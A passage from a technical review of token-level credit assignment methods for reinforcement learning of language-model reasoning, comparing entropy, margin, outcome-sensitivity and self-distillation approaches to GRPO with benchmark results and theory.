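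The next choice is how to treat uncertain (high-entropy) tokens when the solution fails. To test this, He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one group of tokens at a time. In successful solutions, training on the low-entropy tokens took 5.5 times as many steps as training on the high-entropy ones to reach the same accuracy on AIME. In failed solutions, training on the high-entropy tokens converged about 1.5 times faster than training on the others. Their method, HAPO, therefore gives high-entropy tokens more of both the reward and the penalty, though the settings keep every weight between 0.9 and 1.1. HAPO averaged 48.6% with the 7B model and 57.0% with the smaller one.

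Other methods reduce the penalty on uncertain tokens. *ACPO* (2026) compared right and wrong solutions to the same AIME problems and found similar entropy up to the first error, but higher entropy after it in the wrong ones. Much of the uncertainty in a failed solution may therefore result from the mistake, so penalizing it would penalize the steps after the mistake, like step 4 of the running example. ACPO moves the penalty to confident tokens. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) also reduces the penalty on uncertain tokens in failed solutions, on the grounds that one sampled token gives little information about the many alternatives. But confident tokens rarely cause the failure either. If losing the minus sign at a single token lowers the chance of success by 0.50, the policy can't have given that token a probability above 0.5.

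On average, this dispute matters less than it seems. Suppose that half the group succeeds, so GRPO's advantages are ±1, and that a position gets the weight $w_+$ in right solutions and $w_-$ in wrong ones. A next token that leads to success with probability $Q$ then has the expected advantage

$$w_+ Q - w_-(1-Q) = (w_+ + w_-)\,Q - w_-$$

The last term is the same for every possible next token, so it drops out of the expected gradient, as GRPO's baseline does. Only the sum of the two weights remains, and it scales the gradient at that position without changing its direction. The rules still differ in which positions get the larger sums, and they can also differ in noise, in how often they reach the limit on probability changes, and in the effects of rescaling each solution's weights.

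### Close calls

*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces entropy with the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, $M = p_1 - p_2$. Entropy can be high even when one token is a clear favorite, if there are many unlikely alternatives. If one token has a probability of 0.8 and 200 others have 0.001 each, the entropy is 1.56 nats, more than twice that of an even choice between two tokens. The margin is 0.80 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it treats the even choice as more uncertain.

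The method turns the margin into a score $h$, which is 0 for margins of 0.9 or more, 1 for margins of 0.3 or less, and changes linearly in between. The raw weight is $4^h$ when the advantage is positive and $4^{-h}$ when it is negative. Dividing by the mean weight then keeps the solution's average advantage unchanged. Liu and colleagues give an example with three tokens:

| Margin | Score | Share of a positive advantage | Share of a negative advantage |
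|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0 | 0.43 | 1.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 1.71 | 0.43 |

Tokens chosen by a narrow margin therefore get more of the reward and less of the penalty. The trainer already computes the probabilities, so the method needs no extra pass through the model.

With MiniCPM5-2B-Base, the margin method averaged 35.95% accuracy on six sets of competition problems, compared with 29.40% for GRPO. In five comparisons, each using a different sample of training problems, the margin method scored 3.1 to 9.5 points higher. With Qwen3-4B-Base and three samples, the average rose from 23.04% to 27.79%. The largest gains came on problems that GRPO solved some of the time.

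The models also wrote longer answers, with MiniCPM averaging 3,275 tokens instead of 1,208. Answer length correlated with accuracy across the runs, and the two largest gains came where GRPO's answers had shrunk to 652 and 831 tokens. Part of the improvement may come from preventing this shrinkage in short training runs. Liu and colleagues showed that the method beat uniform credit, but they did not compare it with entropy weights or random weights, so they did not establish that close calls are the right tokens to favor.

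### Decaying traces

Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, derive weights from a token's position in the solution. They reformulate generalized advantage estimation to pass each temporal-difference error backward along a trace. The current token receives the full error, the one before it receives the error weighted by λ, the one before that by λ², and so on.

GRPO has no critic and therefore no temporal-difference errors, so GRPO-λ uses the solution's advantage in place of every one of them. Leaving aside the limit on probability changes, a token with $n$ tokens from itself to the end then has the total weight

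$$1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{n-1} = \frac{1-\lambda^n}{1-\lambda}$$

With λ = 0.99, which worked best, this is 1 for the last token, 63 for the hundredth from the end and almost 100 for tokens much earlier. Most tokens in a long solution therefore still get nearly equal credit, but on a larger scale.

A second version multiplies each token's loss by the sum of the trace up to that point, which gives later tokens more weight. For the failed four-step solution, with whole steps as units and λ = 0.5 to make the pattern visible, the two versions give:

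| Step | True advantage | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0 | −1.88 | −1.00 |
| 2. Finds a helpful substitution | +0.25 | −1.75 | −1.50 |
| 3. Loses a minus sign | −0.50 | −1.50 | −1.75 |
| 4. Calculates on and states a wrong answer | −0.25 | −1.00 | −1.88 |

Neither pattern reflects how much each step contributed, because the weights contain no information about that. Both versions still beat GRPO in training and did about equally well, although their weights are skewed in opposite directions. On five benchmarks, the first version raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 42.9% to 45.1%, and it raised the averages of three smaller models by 1.2 to 5.8 points.

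The trace may not be the reason, because Parthasarathi and colleagues also cap negative advantages at −0.1 to stabilize training, which makes failures count for far less than successes. In a different setting, *TIDE* (2026) found that giving later tokens more weight was no better than uniform credit. Position does matter somewhat, though, since *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) got better results from training on the last 20% of each response than on the first 20%.

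### Tokens that move the answer

A token's entropy and position don't depend on the solution's final answer. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) change tokens in a finished solution and measure the effect on the model's probabilities for the final answer. Their method, OAR, has two versions. The first, OAR-P, replaces one token at a time with a meaningless padding token. The token's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answer probabilities before and after the replacement, $I_t = D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P^{(t)})$.

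Like entropy, this measure sets a limit, since hiding a token with importance $I_t$ can change the probability of a correct answer by at most $\sqrt{I_t/2}$, or 0.1 for an importance of 0.02. OAR-G approximates the measure by adding a little noise to the numerical representations of all the tokens and calculating, in a single backward pass, how strongly each token affects the answer.

Both versions rescale the logarithms of the scores to run from 0 to 1 within a solution. Tokens below a threshold τ lose credit and tokens above it gain:

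$$w = \begin{cases} I/\tau & \text{if } I < \tau \\ 1 + \beta\,\dfrac{I-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } I \ge \tau\end{cases}$$

With τ = 0.4 and β = 2, scores of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 give raw weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 3. Dividing these by their mean gives final weights of 0, 0.44, 0.89 and 2.67.

To check whether the scores find important tokens, Li and colleagues used a counterfactual test as an oracle. In a correct solution, they replaced one token with the policy's second choice and let the policy finish, always taking the most probable token. If the answer became wrong, the original token counted as pivotal. Across 500 solutions and at every cutoff, the tokens that OAR ranked highest included far more of the pivotal ones than the tokens with the highest entropy did, and OAR-P did best.

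The oracle relies on a single continuation per token, and rounding errors in replayed prefixes can change which tokens seem critical. It also covers only correct solutions, but training has to assign blame in failed ones. OAR-P hides tokens rather than resampling from them, so when it hides part of the helpful substitution in step 2, the later lines that follow from it are still there. The model can read the answer from those lines, so a decisive early token may get a low score.

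The training experiments include a control with random weights between 0 and 1. The averages for the two larger models cover five benchmarks and include some results for 32 attempts per problem, while those for the smallest model cover three benchmarks with one attempt:

| Weights | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (GRPO) | 47.8% | 51.3% | 57.3% |
| Random | 47.8% | 51.1% | 56.8% |
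| Entropy | 48.9% | 52.5% | 57.9% |
| OAR-G | 49.2% | 53.2% | 59.2% |
| OAR-P | 49.7% | 53.7% | 59.5% |

Random weights did not help, so the gains don't come merely from treating tokens unequally. *TIDE* reached the same conclusion with a stricter control, random weights that varied as much as its own. It also found that entropy alone gave part of its gain. But OAR's lead over entropy weights is only 0.3 to 1.6 points. How OAR applied its scores made a bigger difference. On 500 MATH problems, OAR-G scored 78.1% with a low threshold and 74.2% with a high one, compared with 75.8% for GRPO. Boosting some tokens without reducing the weight of any made training unstable and lowered accuracy to 61.3%.

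OAR-G takes 1.4 times as long as GRPO per token in the update phase, and OAR-P takes 4.2 times as long even when it processes the altered solutions in parallel. These solutions had at most 1,024 tokens. OAR-P needs one pass through the model for every token, so its computation per token rises with the length of the solution.

### Two meanings of sensitivity

CSCR, the method in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026), gives less credit to tokens that are sensitive to praise or criticism in the prompt. It adds a comment to the prompt saying that the coming solution is correct and brilliant, or that it is wrong and terrible, and calculates how much the probability of each token in the fixed solution changes. OAR gives sensitive tokens more credit, but it measures sensitivity by how much a token affects the answer.

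In 400 solutions, more than 82% of tokens hardly shifted in response to either comment. Of those that shifted clearly in response to both, 91 to 96% moved in the same direction, even though the comments were opposites. Large shifts were common for words such as "But", "So" and "Wait", and rare for digits and mathematical symbols. He et al. conclude that the shifts show which wording is easy to replace, not which tokens are right.

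CSCR takes the larger of the two shifts, $s$, measured as a change in log-probability. Below 0.05 a token keeps a weight of 1. Above that, its weight is

$$w = 1 - 0.2\,\big(1 - e^{-10(s - 0.05)}\big)$$

which is 0.83 for a shift of 0.25 and never falls below 0.8. The method then rescales the weights to average 1. Averaged over five sets of competition problems, accuracy rose from GRPO's 49.0% to 53.7% with Qwen3-1.7B and from 71.2% to 73.3% with Qwen3-4B.

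The results of OAR and CSCR are compatible, and the two methods may even favor similar tokens. Li and colleagues show examples in which OAR-P gives high scores to symbols that matter for the answer and low scores to stylistic wording. CSCR also shifts credit from connecting words to numbers and symbols. Both methods differ more sharply from training on uncertain tokens, which gives full weight to words like "wait" and none to most parts of formulas. Nobody in these studies scored the same solutions with all three measures, so the amount of overlap is unknown.

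In CSCR's own control experiment, slightly increasing the weight of sensitive tokens also beat GRPO, though by less than decreasing it did. This makes it hard to say why the method works, since part of the gain may have little to do with which tokens deserve credit. The change is small. Given the measured share of sensitive tokens, the other tokens gain less than 4% in weight. Larger reductions, to 0.5 or 0, made training collapse.

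*Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) provides some support for reducing credit. Pan, Fu and colleagues reworded problems or added irrelevant details, without changing the answer, and measured how much the probability of each token in a solution changed. Words that signal reflection were 2.7 times as sensitive as the average token, while numbers were about a third as sensitive. Their method, SCAPO, lowers the advantages of unusually sensitive tokens early in training. Accuracy on the AIME problems of 2024 to 2026 was 5.6 points higher than with GRPO for Qwen3-4B-Base and 4.2 points higher for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

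### Positive weights cannot change a sign

Multiplying the advantage by a positive weight does not change its sign. In a failed solution $A_i$ is negative, so $w_{i,t}A_i$ is negative for every token with a positive weight. The helpful substitution in the running example can get a smaller penalty than the error, or no penalty if its weight is 0, but a positive weight cannot turn the penalty into a reward.

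Better measurement of importance does not solve this. Suppose a method knew the exact size of each step's effect, but not its direction, and set the weights in proportion:

| Step | True advantage | GRPO | Weight | Weighted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Finds a helpful substitution | +0.25 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3. Loses a minus sign | −0.50 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
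| 4. Calculates on and states a wrong answer | −0.25 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The restatement avoids the penalty and the error gets a larger one, which is an improvement. But the substitution gets the same penalty as under GRPO because it mattered. If it had helped even more, its weight, and therefore its penalty, would have been higher. Similarly, in successful solutions, an important mistake that the model later repaired gets extra reward.

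As with GRPO, these errors can cancel over many solutions. If the weights depend only on the prefix, the expected gradient at each position keeps its direction. This guarantee does not apply to OAR, whose weights also depend on the text that follows. When all solutions in a group fail, GRPO gives every token an advantage of zero, so weighting the tokens provides no training signal.

Several methods can reward a good step in a failed solution. Some, such as VinePPO, compare values before and after the step. Others compare branches, and SCRL rewards subproblems separately. VPPO rewards such steps when few enough solutions in the group succeed.

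Another option is to add a correction to the advantage instead of multiplying it. KTAE bases its correction on how often a token occurs in right and wrong solutions. In the OAR comparison, it averaged 59.0% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, close to OAR. *ERPO* (2026) adds a correction whose sign depends on both the written token and the outcome. SCAPO's correction is also additive but can only lower an advantage, so it can turn a small reward into a penalty.

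Changing the sign of a token's advantage is dangerous if the new sign is unreliable. He and colleagues tested this by telling the model the correct answer and measuring which tokens became more or less probable. For the tokens with the largest shifts, they let the direction of the shift decide the sign of the advantage. This reversed the sign for only 1.5 to 5% of tokens, but within about 30 updates the average reward fell from roughly 0.8 to zero, and the model was repeating words such as "the" and "but" until it reached the length limit.

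## Signals from a model that has seen the answer

He and colleagues tried to set the sign of a token's advantage by how its probability shifted when the model was shown the answer, but training collapsed. Several other methods train on such shifts successfully, at least on some tasks. They build on distillation, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities of a teacher model.

### How a teacher scores a token

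Ordinary distillation trains the student on text that the teacher wrote, so the student never practices recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation the student writes the solution, and the teacher only calculates how probable it finds each token. The AI company Thinking Machines, in *On-Policy Distillation*, gives the token $y_t$ after the prefix $s_t$ the advantage

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

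where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The advantage is positive if the teacher finds the token more probable than the student does.

Suppose the student has reached the point in step 3 of the running example where it must write a sign:

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus | 0.80 | 0.98 | +0.20 |
| Plus | 0.20 | 0.02 | −2.30 |

If the student writes the plus sign, that token gets −2.30 whatever the final answer is. The tokens of the helpful substitution can get positive advantages even if the solution fails. Since the signal doesn't depend on the outcome, training can also use unfinished solutions.

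The log-ratio concerns only the next token and ignores what follows, so it does not estimate the advantage as defined by values. In one example from Thinking Machines, a student with 4 billion parameters treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and overlooks that the ice melts. A teacher with 235 billion parameters gives low probabilities to the tokens that begin the misguided phrases. It doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it. Step 4 of the running example would probably also get little blame, because most models would continue from the faulty line in the same way.

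Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen3 team, which applied reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation to similar starting models. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% on the 2024 AIME problems after 17,920 GPU hours, and distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800. But this kind of distillation needs a teacher that is already better than the student, and developers of the strongest models don't have one.

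### The same model as its own teacher

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) presents Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which gives the student extra information instead of relying on a better model. After a failed attempt, SDPO builds a new prompt that contains the problem, a correct solution if another attempt in the group found one, and any feedback from the environment, such as a runtime error. Given this prompt, the same model recalculates the probabilities of the tokens in the failed attempt, which takes one pass over the existing text and no new sampling.

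In one example, the model had to write a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. With the feedback "Don't include n" in its prompt, it gave lower probabilities to the few tokens that set the end of the range and left the other probabilities almost unchanged.

If an attempt succeeded, SDPO puts it in the teacher's prompt as the correct solution. Language models are good at copying text from their prompts, so the teacher probably assigns nearly every token a higher probability than the student did. Training would then reinforce the whole solution, including its detours, much as GRPO does.

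SDPO also scores tokens that the student didn't write. At each position, it compares the two sets of probabilities for the student's 100 most likely next tokens, plus one term that covers all other tokens. A single update would therefore make the plus sign in the table above less probable and the minus sign more probable, whichever the student had written.

Hübotter and colleagues first tested SDPO on science questions and on choosing the right software tool call, where the only feedback was whether an answer was correct. Averaged over five tasks and two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, SDPO scored 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. The largest difference was in chemistry with Olmo3-7B-Instruct, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. GRPO scored higher in biology with both models. On average, SDPO's responses were less than a third as long as GRPO's.

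The second test used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with error messages and failed test cases as feedback. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% accuracy with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated solutions. Both methods were trained and evaluated on the same 131 problems, so the result is little evidence of how they would perform on new ones, although half of the test cases stayed hidden during training.

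SDPO differs from GRPO both in how much information it uses and in how finely it distributes credit. To separate the two, Hübotter and colleagues compared three versions on the programming problems:

- The full version gives an advantage to each of the 100 most likely tokens at every position.
- The token version gives an advantage only to the most likely token at every position.
- The sequence version averages the advantages of all the tokens in a solution and gives every token that average, so its credit is as coarse as GRPO's.

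The full version did best, followed by the token version and then the sequence version, but even the sequence version clearly beat GRPO. So part of SDPO's gain comes from the feedback rather than from locating good and bad tokens. For instance, the sequence version can learn from a group in which every attempt fails, where GRPO's advantages are all zero. The full version also tells the student which alternatives to prefer, so its lead over the token version doesn't come only from locating tokens better. The gap between the token and sequence versions is the closest measure of what assigning credit more finely adds.

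### Credit for generic text

In May 2026, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, examined what the self-distillation signal measures. They assume that the model's probabilities with and without the feedback $z$ belong to one consistent joint distribution. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t, z)}{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)} = \log\frac{P(z \mid s_t, y_t)}{P(z \mid s_t)}$$

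A token's signal is thus how much it raises the log-probability of the feedback. If the feedback is that the solution was correct, the signal is the change in the logarithm of the value. For the four steps of the running example, these changes are 0, +0.41, −1.10 and minus infinity. The last is infinite because no successful solution contains step 4 after that prefix, so a perfect teacher would give it a probability of zero. Real teachers only approximate these probabilities, but the log-ratio has no lower limit, so a few tokens can dominate an update.

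Shen and colleagues' criticism is that a token can make the feedback more probable without having anything to do with the problem. In a response to a programming problem, the signal rewarded the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" about as strongly as the choice of algorithm. Their correction, CREDIT, replaces the problem in the teacher's prompt with another problem $x'$ from the same batch, keeping the response and the feedback. It then subtracts a fraction of the resulting log-probability:

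$$R_t = \log\frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, z)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x)} - 0.1\,\log \pi_T(y_t \mid x', z)$$

(The formula omits the earlier tokens of the response, which all three terms share.) Suppose two candidate next tokens each have a probability of 0.2 under the student and 0.3 under the teacher, so both start with a signal of +0.41. Given the unrelated problem, the teacher still assigns 0.3 to the first token but only 0.003 to the second. The corrected signals are +0.53 and +0.99, so training now favors the second token, which fits this problem in particular.

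| Average on science and tool use | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.4% | 54.6% |
| SDPO | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| CREDIT | 67.0% | 68.2% |

More than half of CREDIT's lead over SDPO with OLMo comes from biology, where accuracy rose from 42.0% to 54.1%. Each figure has a margin of error of more than 11 points. On LiveCodeBench, CREDIT raised accuracy from 48.1% to 49.8% and took about 1% more time per step. Subtracting a larger fraction made the results worse.

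The correction can also be wrong about a token. If the feedback includes a full solution, the teacher may copy an essential line from it even when the prompt contains a different problem, and CREDIT would then treat that line as generic. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that feedback paired with an unrelated problem is unlike the prompts a model usually gets.

### When teacher and student disagree

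Some of the teacher's preferences depend on information that the student can't work out. Suppose the student has made no progress on a problem and is about to guess. A teacher with the answer 12 in its prompt gives "12" a very high probability at that point. Training on this signal teaches the student to guess 12 on this problem, which doesn't help with any other. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) argues that the training objective is ill-posed whenever the teacher's predictions depend on information hidden from the student. It also argues that training on this objective can leak that information into the student and become unstable in long runs.

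In *DemoPSD*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) treat strong disagreement between teacher and student as a sign of such leakage. At each position they measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities, which one tree method also uses to find forking points. They convert the divergence into a coefficient α between 0 and 0.15 and multiply the teacher's signal by 1 − α. For the plus and minus signs above, the divergence is about 0.047. With a medium sensitivity setting, α is 0.12, and the penalty for the plus sign shrinks from −2.30 to −2.02.

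In this case the method weakens a correct signal. The teacher and student may disagree because the teacher has seen the answer or because the student has made a mistake, and we can't tell which from the divergence alone.

DemoPSD still outperformed SDPO. Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained with DemoPSD averaged 65.1% on science questions from the training domains, compared with 63.4% with SDPO and 60.5% with GRPO. On GPQA, a set of harder science questions, SDPO's accuracy fell during training, from 40.5% to 28.6% in chemistry. DemoPSD's accuracy held steady and finished 7.9 points above SDPO's on average. Such a large difference is surprising from so mild a change, since the average α was only 0.03 to 0.06. Li and colleagues tuned the sensitivity separately for each domain, and in biology one of the two settings they tried did no better than SDPO.

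Moeini, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Feedback for Mixed-Policy Distillation*, compare the teacher with itself before and after it receives written feedback from a judge. This removes style differences unrelated to the feedback. They also object that log-ratios exaggerate changes in rare tokens. A rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.02 has a log-ratio of 0.69, while a rise from 0.40 to 0.60 has a log-ratio of only 0.41. They instead score a rise by dividing it by the distance from the starting probability to 1, which gives 0.01 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

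They also point out that when the teacher scores the student's own text, advice to try a different method affects the teacher's probabilities only while the student could still switch. Once the student is well into another approach, most of the advice is no longer relevant to the next token. They therefore also train on solutions the teacher writes.

### Rubrics as the extra information

The teacher's extra information can be a rubric, a list of criteria for doing the task well, instead of a solution. In *Using Experience Twice* (November 2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues used rubrics this way to train agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. The policy attempts a task eight times, reads the attempts without seeing their rewards, and writes four candidate rubrics. A separate, fixed model checks how well each attempt meets each criterion.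 The method keeps the rubric whose scores best match the ranking of the attempts by reward. One rubric for buying a women's top included checking before purchase that the price was below $30.

The method then recalculates the probability of every token with the rubric in the prompt and adds the log-ratio, multiplied by 0.01, to GRPO's advantage. Success rates were:

| | ALFWorld, 1.7B | ALFWorld, 4B | WebShop, 1.7B | WebShop, 4B |
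|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.9% | 74.1% | 55.4% | 66.2% |
| With rubrics | 66.0% | 77.4% | 63.0% | 77.1% |

On WebShop, choosing one of the four rubrics at random gave 59.6% and 69.9%, so about half of the smaller model's gain and a third of the larger model's didn't depend on how the rubric was chosen. With a factor of 0.01, even a log-ratio of −2.30 only changes an advantage of −1 to −1.023. The ablations vary the rubrics and the size of the correction but not its placement, so they don't show that the gains come from crediting the right tokens. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a rubric can separate good attempts from bad ones without helping to assign credit within an attempt.

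### Replacing the first wrong step

The student can learn from a low probability what to avoid, but often not what to write instead. *InT* (Intervention Training; Yang, Bai and colleagues, January 2026) has the model write the correction. Given its own failed solution and a reference solution, the model checks the steps of the failed one in order, identifies the first wrong step and writes a replacement for it. Replacements are usually under 200 tokens long, while the solutions are nearly 7,000 tokens long. Yang and colleagues discard any replacement that contains the final answer.

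They tested the replacements on 334 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts, having the same model continue from different points:

| Continuing from | Success rate | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098% | 40 |
| Just before the first error | 0.073% | 31 |
| Just after the first error | 0.071% | 29 |
| The replacement step | 1.56% | 80 |
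| A replacement written without the reference | 0.171% | 47 |

(The rates are hard to reconcile with the stated 32 continuations per problem. Even one success on each of 29 problems would come to 0.27%.)

The second and third rows show a weakness of value-based credit assignment. The model did almost equally badly before and after its first error, so the error's advantage was close to zero. Resampling would not have revealed the error, because the policy had no realistic chance of solving these problems anyway. Comparing the attempt with a reference solution can still identify it.

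InT fine-tunes the model on the steps before the error and the replacement, with nothing after it. From the failed solution in the running example, the model would learn the restatement, the substitution and a third step with the minus sign in place. In a trial on 235 problems, the fine-tuned model solved 202 at least once. Leaving out the steps before the error lowered this to 162, while adding the rest of a successful solution instead lowered it to 111. Yang and colleagues suggest that the longer text narrows the range of solutions the model explores later. Preparing the data still requires resampling, because they keep only replacements from which at least one of 32 continuations succeeds. This filter left 1,076 of 4,048 training problems.

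Ordinary GRPO follows for 400 steps. The averages below cover four sets of competition problems, two of which count a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds:

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of four test sets | Training problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 25.1% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 23.5% | 32.0% | 13.5% |
| Reference solutions, then GRPO | 11.6% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Rewritten whole solutions, then GRPO | 15.5% | 28.7% | 23.2% |
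| InT, then GRPO | 25.6% | 34.9% | 28.8% |

GRPO alone accounts for almost 12 of the nearly 14 points gained on IMO-AnswerBench, the result the abstract emphasizes. The evidence is clearer that the form of the correction matters. Imitating the reference solutions left the model worse than before training, while a short replacement within the model's own text helped. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the low probability the model assigns to the reference text, which means that imitating it requires larger changes to the model's usual behavior.

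### Skipping the work

A model that has a solution in its prompt doesn't need to explore, express uncertainty or check its work. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 100 mathematics problems, with and without a full solution in the prompt. Without the solution, its responses averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With it, they averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words.

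Imitating this confident style lowers accuracy. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct unaided solutions, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems fell from 54.8% to 51.0%. Fine-tuning it on 800 correct aided solutions instead lowered accuracy to 20.2%. Training with SDPO on a broad set of mathematics problems, with full solutions in the teacher's prompt, cut accuracy on the same test by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. Accuracy fell less when the teacher's prompt included only the final write-up and not the reasoning behind it.

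One experiment tested whether the loss of doubt causes the damage by training with GRPO but giving ten words that express doubt an advantage of −0.5 or lower, even in correct solutions. Accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO. Response length and expressions of doubt fell together, so the experiment doesn't fully separate their effects.

Kim and colleagues attribute SDPO's success elsewhere to the narrow range of the tasks. The chemistry questions come in six types, and the programming test uses the same problems as training. A model can learn short, confident routines for familiar problems, but it needs to be able to change course on unfamiliar ones. When they varied the number of mathematics training problems, SDPO learned faster than GRPO with up to 128 problems but had a lower training score at 512.

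Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, question how much the solution contributes at all. Their student, Qwen3-1.7B, answered mathematics problems directly, and a frozen copy in thinking mode, which reasons at length before answering, scored the text. Afterwards they tested the student in thinking mode. After 100 training steps, the gains over the starting model were:

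| In the teacher's prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| No reference | 1.8 |
| The answer to a different problem | 1.7 |
| The correct answer | 2.4 |
| A polished solution | 3.1 |
| A complete reasoning trace | 2.4 |

More than half of the largest gain appeared even when the teacher had no reference. The additional 1.3 points from the polished solution were not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. When the student wrote long reasoning traces during training instead of direct answers, the gains turned into losses. The training signal then covered only the first 1,024 tokens of each trace, so the length of the reasoning may not be the only cause. Teachers with references lowered the probability of words that express reconsideration, but relaxing the training signal at those words hardly changed how often the student used them. This makes it less certain that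 suppressed doubt explains the losses.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, cites relative losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length and ranks the final answer alone as the riskiest thing to show a teacher. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the final answer alone worked about as well as a complete trace.

### Missing solutions and weak teachers

SDPO can take its correct solutions from the student's own attempts, so it doesn't need an answer key with worked solutions. But if every attempt fails and the environment returns nothing beyond the failure, the teacher has no extra information. DemoPSD skips such problems, and by the end of training it could use 65% to 91% of its samples, depending on the domain. On the programming problems, SDPO reached 39.9% with error messages and test results alone, 42.6% with the student's correct solutions alone,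 and 48.3% with both.

A teacher also has to be good at using the information it is given. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with the size of the Qwen3 model and was small for the smallest ones. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues found that a weighted average of the two methods' advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, worked much better than SDPO alone for a 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly worse for larger ones. The teacher can also get worse during training. When it was always an exact copy of the current student, the best accuracy on the programming problems was 36.1%, compared with 48.8% for a frozen teacher and about 50% for one that changed slowly.

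InT depends on the model's ability to compare two solutions and follow detailed instructions. Replacement steps from a 30-billion-parameter model led to at least one success on 101 of the 334 hard problems, compared with 80 when the 4-billion-parameter model wrote its own. Steps from a 4-billion-parameter model built mainly for reasoning led to success on only 73, partly because that model often started solving the problem in the middle of the comparison.

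## Whether finer credit pays for its cost

Most of these methods beat GRPO in their own papers, but they tend to use more computation, more training text or information that GRPO doesn't use. A developer with a fixed budget could instead use it to sample more solutions in the ordinary way.

### What theory says about outcomes and steps

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes doesn't need far more data than learning from step rewards.

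They consider a fixed set of $n$ attempts by an old policy, each $H$ steps long. Every step has a true reward, but the learner sees only the total. It therefore fits a function that assigns a reward to each step, choosing the one whose totals best match the observed totals. Any algorithm that needs step rewards can then use this function. If the true reward function is among the candidates, then with high probability the function's estimate of a new policy's expected total is off by at most a constant times

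$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate functions and δ the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy and the old one take the same action in the same state.

Suppose a task consists of 20 choices between left and right, and the state records only which choice comes next. The old policy chooses at random, and the new one always goes left. The new policy makes each of its choices twice as often as the old one does, so $C$ is 2. But it produces its whole sequence 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often. A simpler analysis would depend on this second ratio, which can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

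The difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. The fitted function might rate the first half of one attempt 0.3 too high and the second half 0.3 too low, and do the reverse for another attempt. Both totals would be right, but a new policy that joined the two overrated halves would appear 0.6 better than it is. If both attempts pass through the same state in the middle, however, the problem should show up in the old data. What happens after a state depends only on that state, so both beginnings lead to the same mix of endings. The error in an ending cannot cancel two different errors in the beginnings, so some totals will be wrong. If the function fits the totals well, its error up to any frequently visited state must therefore be nearly the same for all attempts that reach that state. The new policy can reach the remaining states at most $C$ times as often as the old one did, which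 limits the effect of errors there.

The factor $H^{3/2}$ can make a large difference in practice, even though theorists treat polynomial factors as minor compared with exponential ones. To keep the bound constant, $n$ must grow with $H^3$, so attempts with ten times as many steps might require 1,000 times as much data. Even a factor of ten is enough to make a training method impractical. The bound is an upper limit, and Jia and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could lower it.

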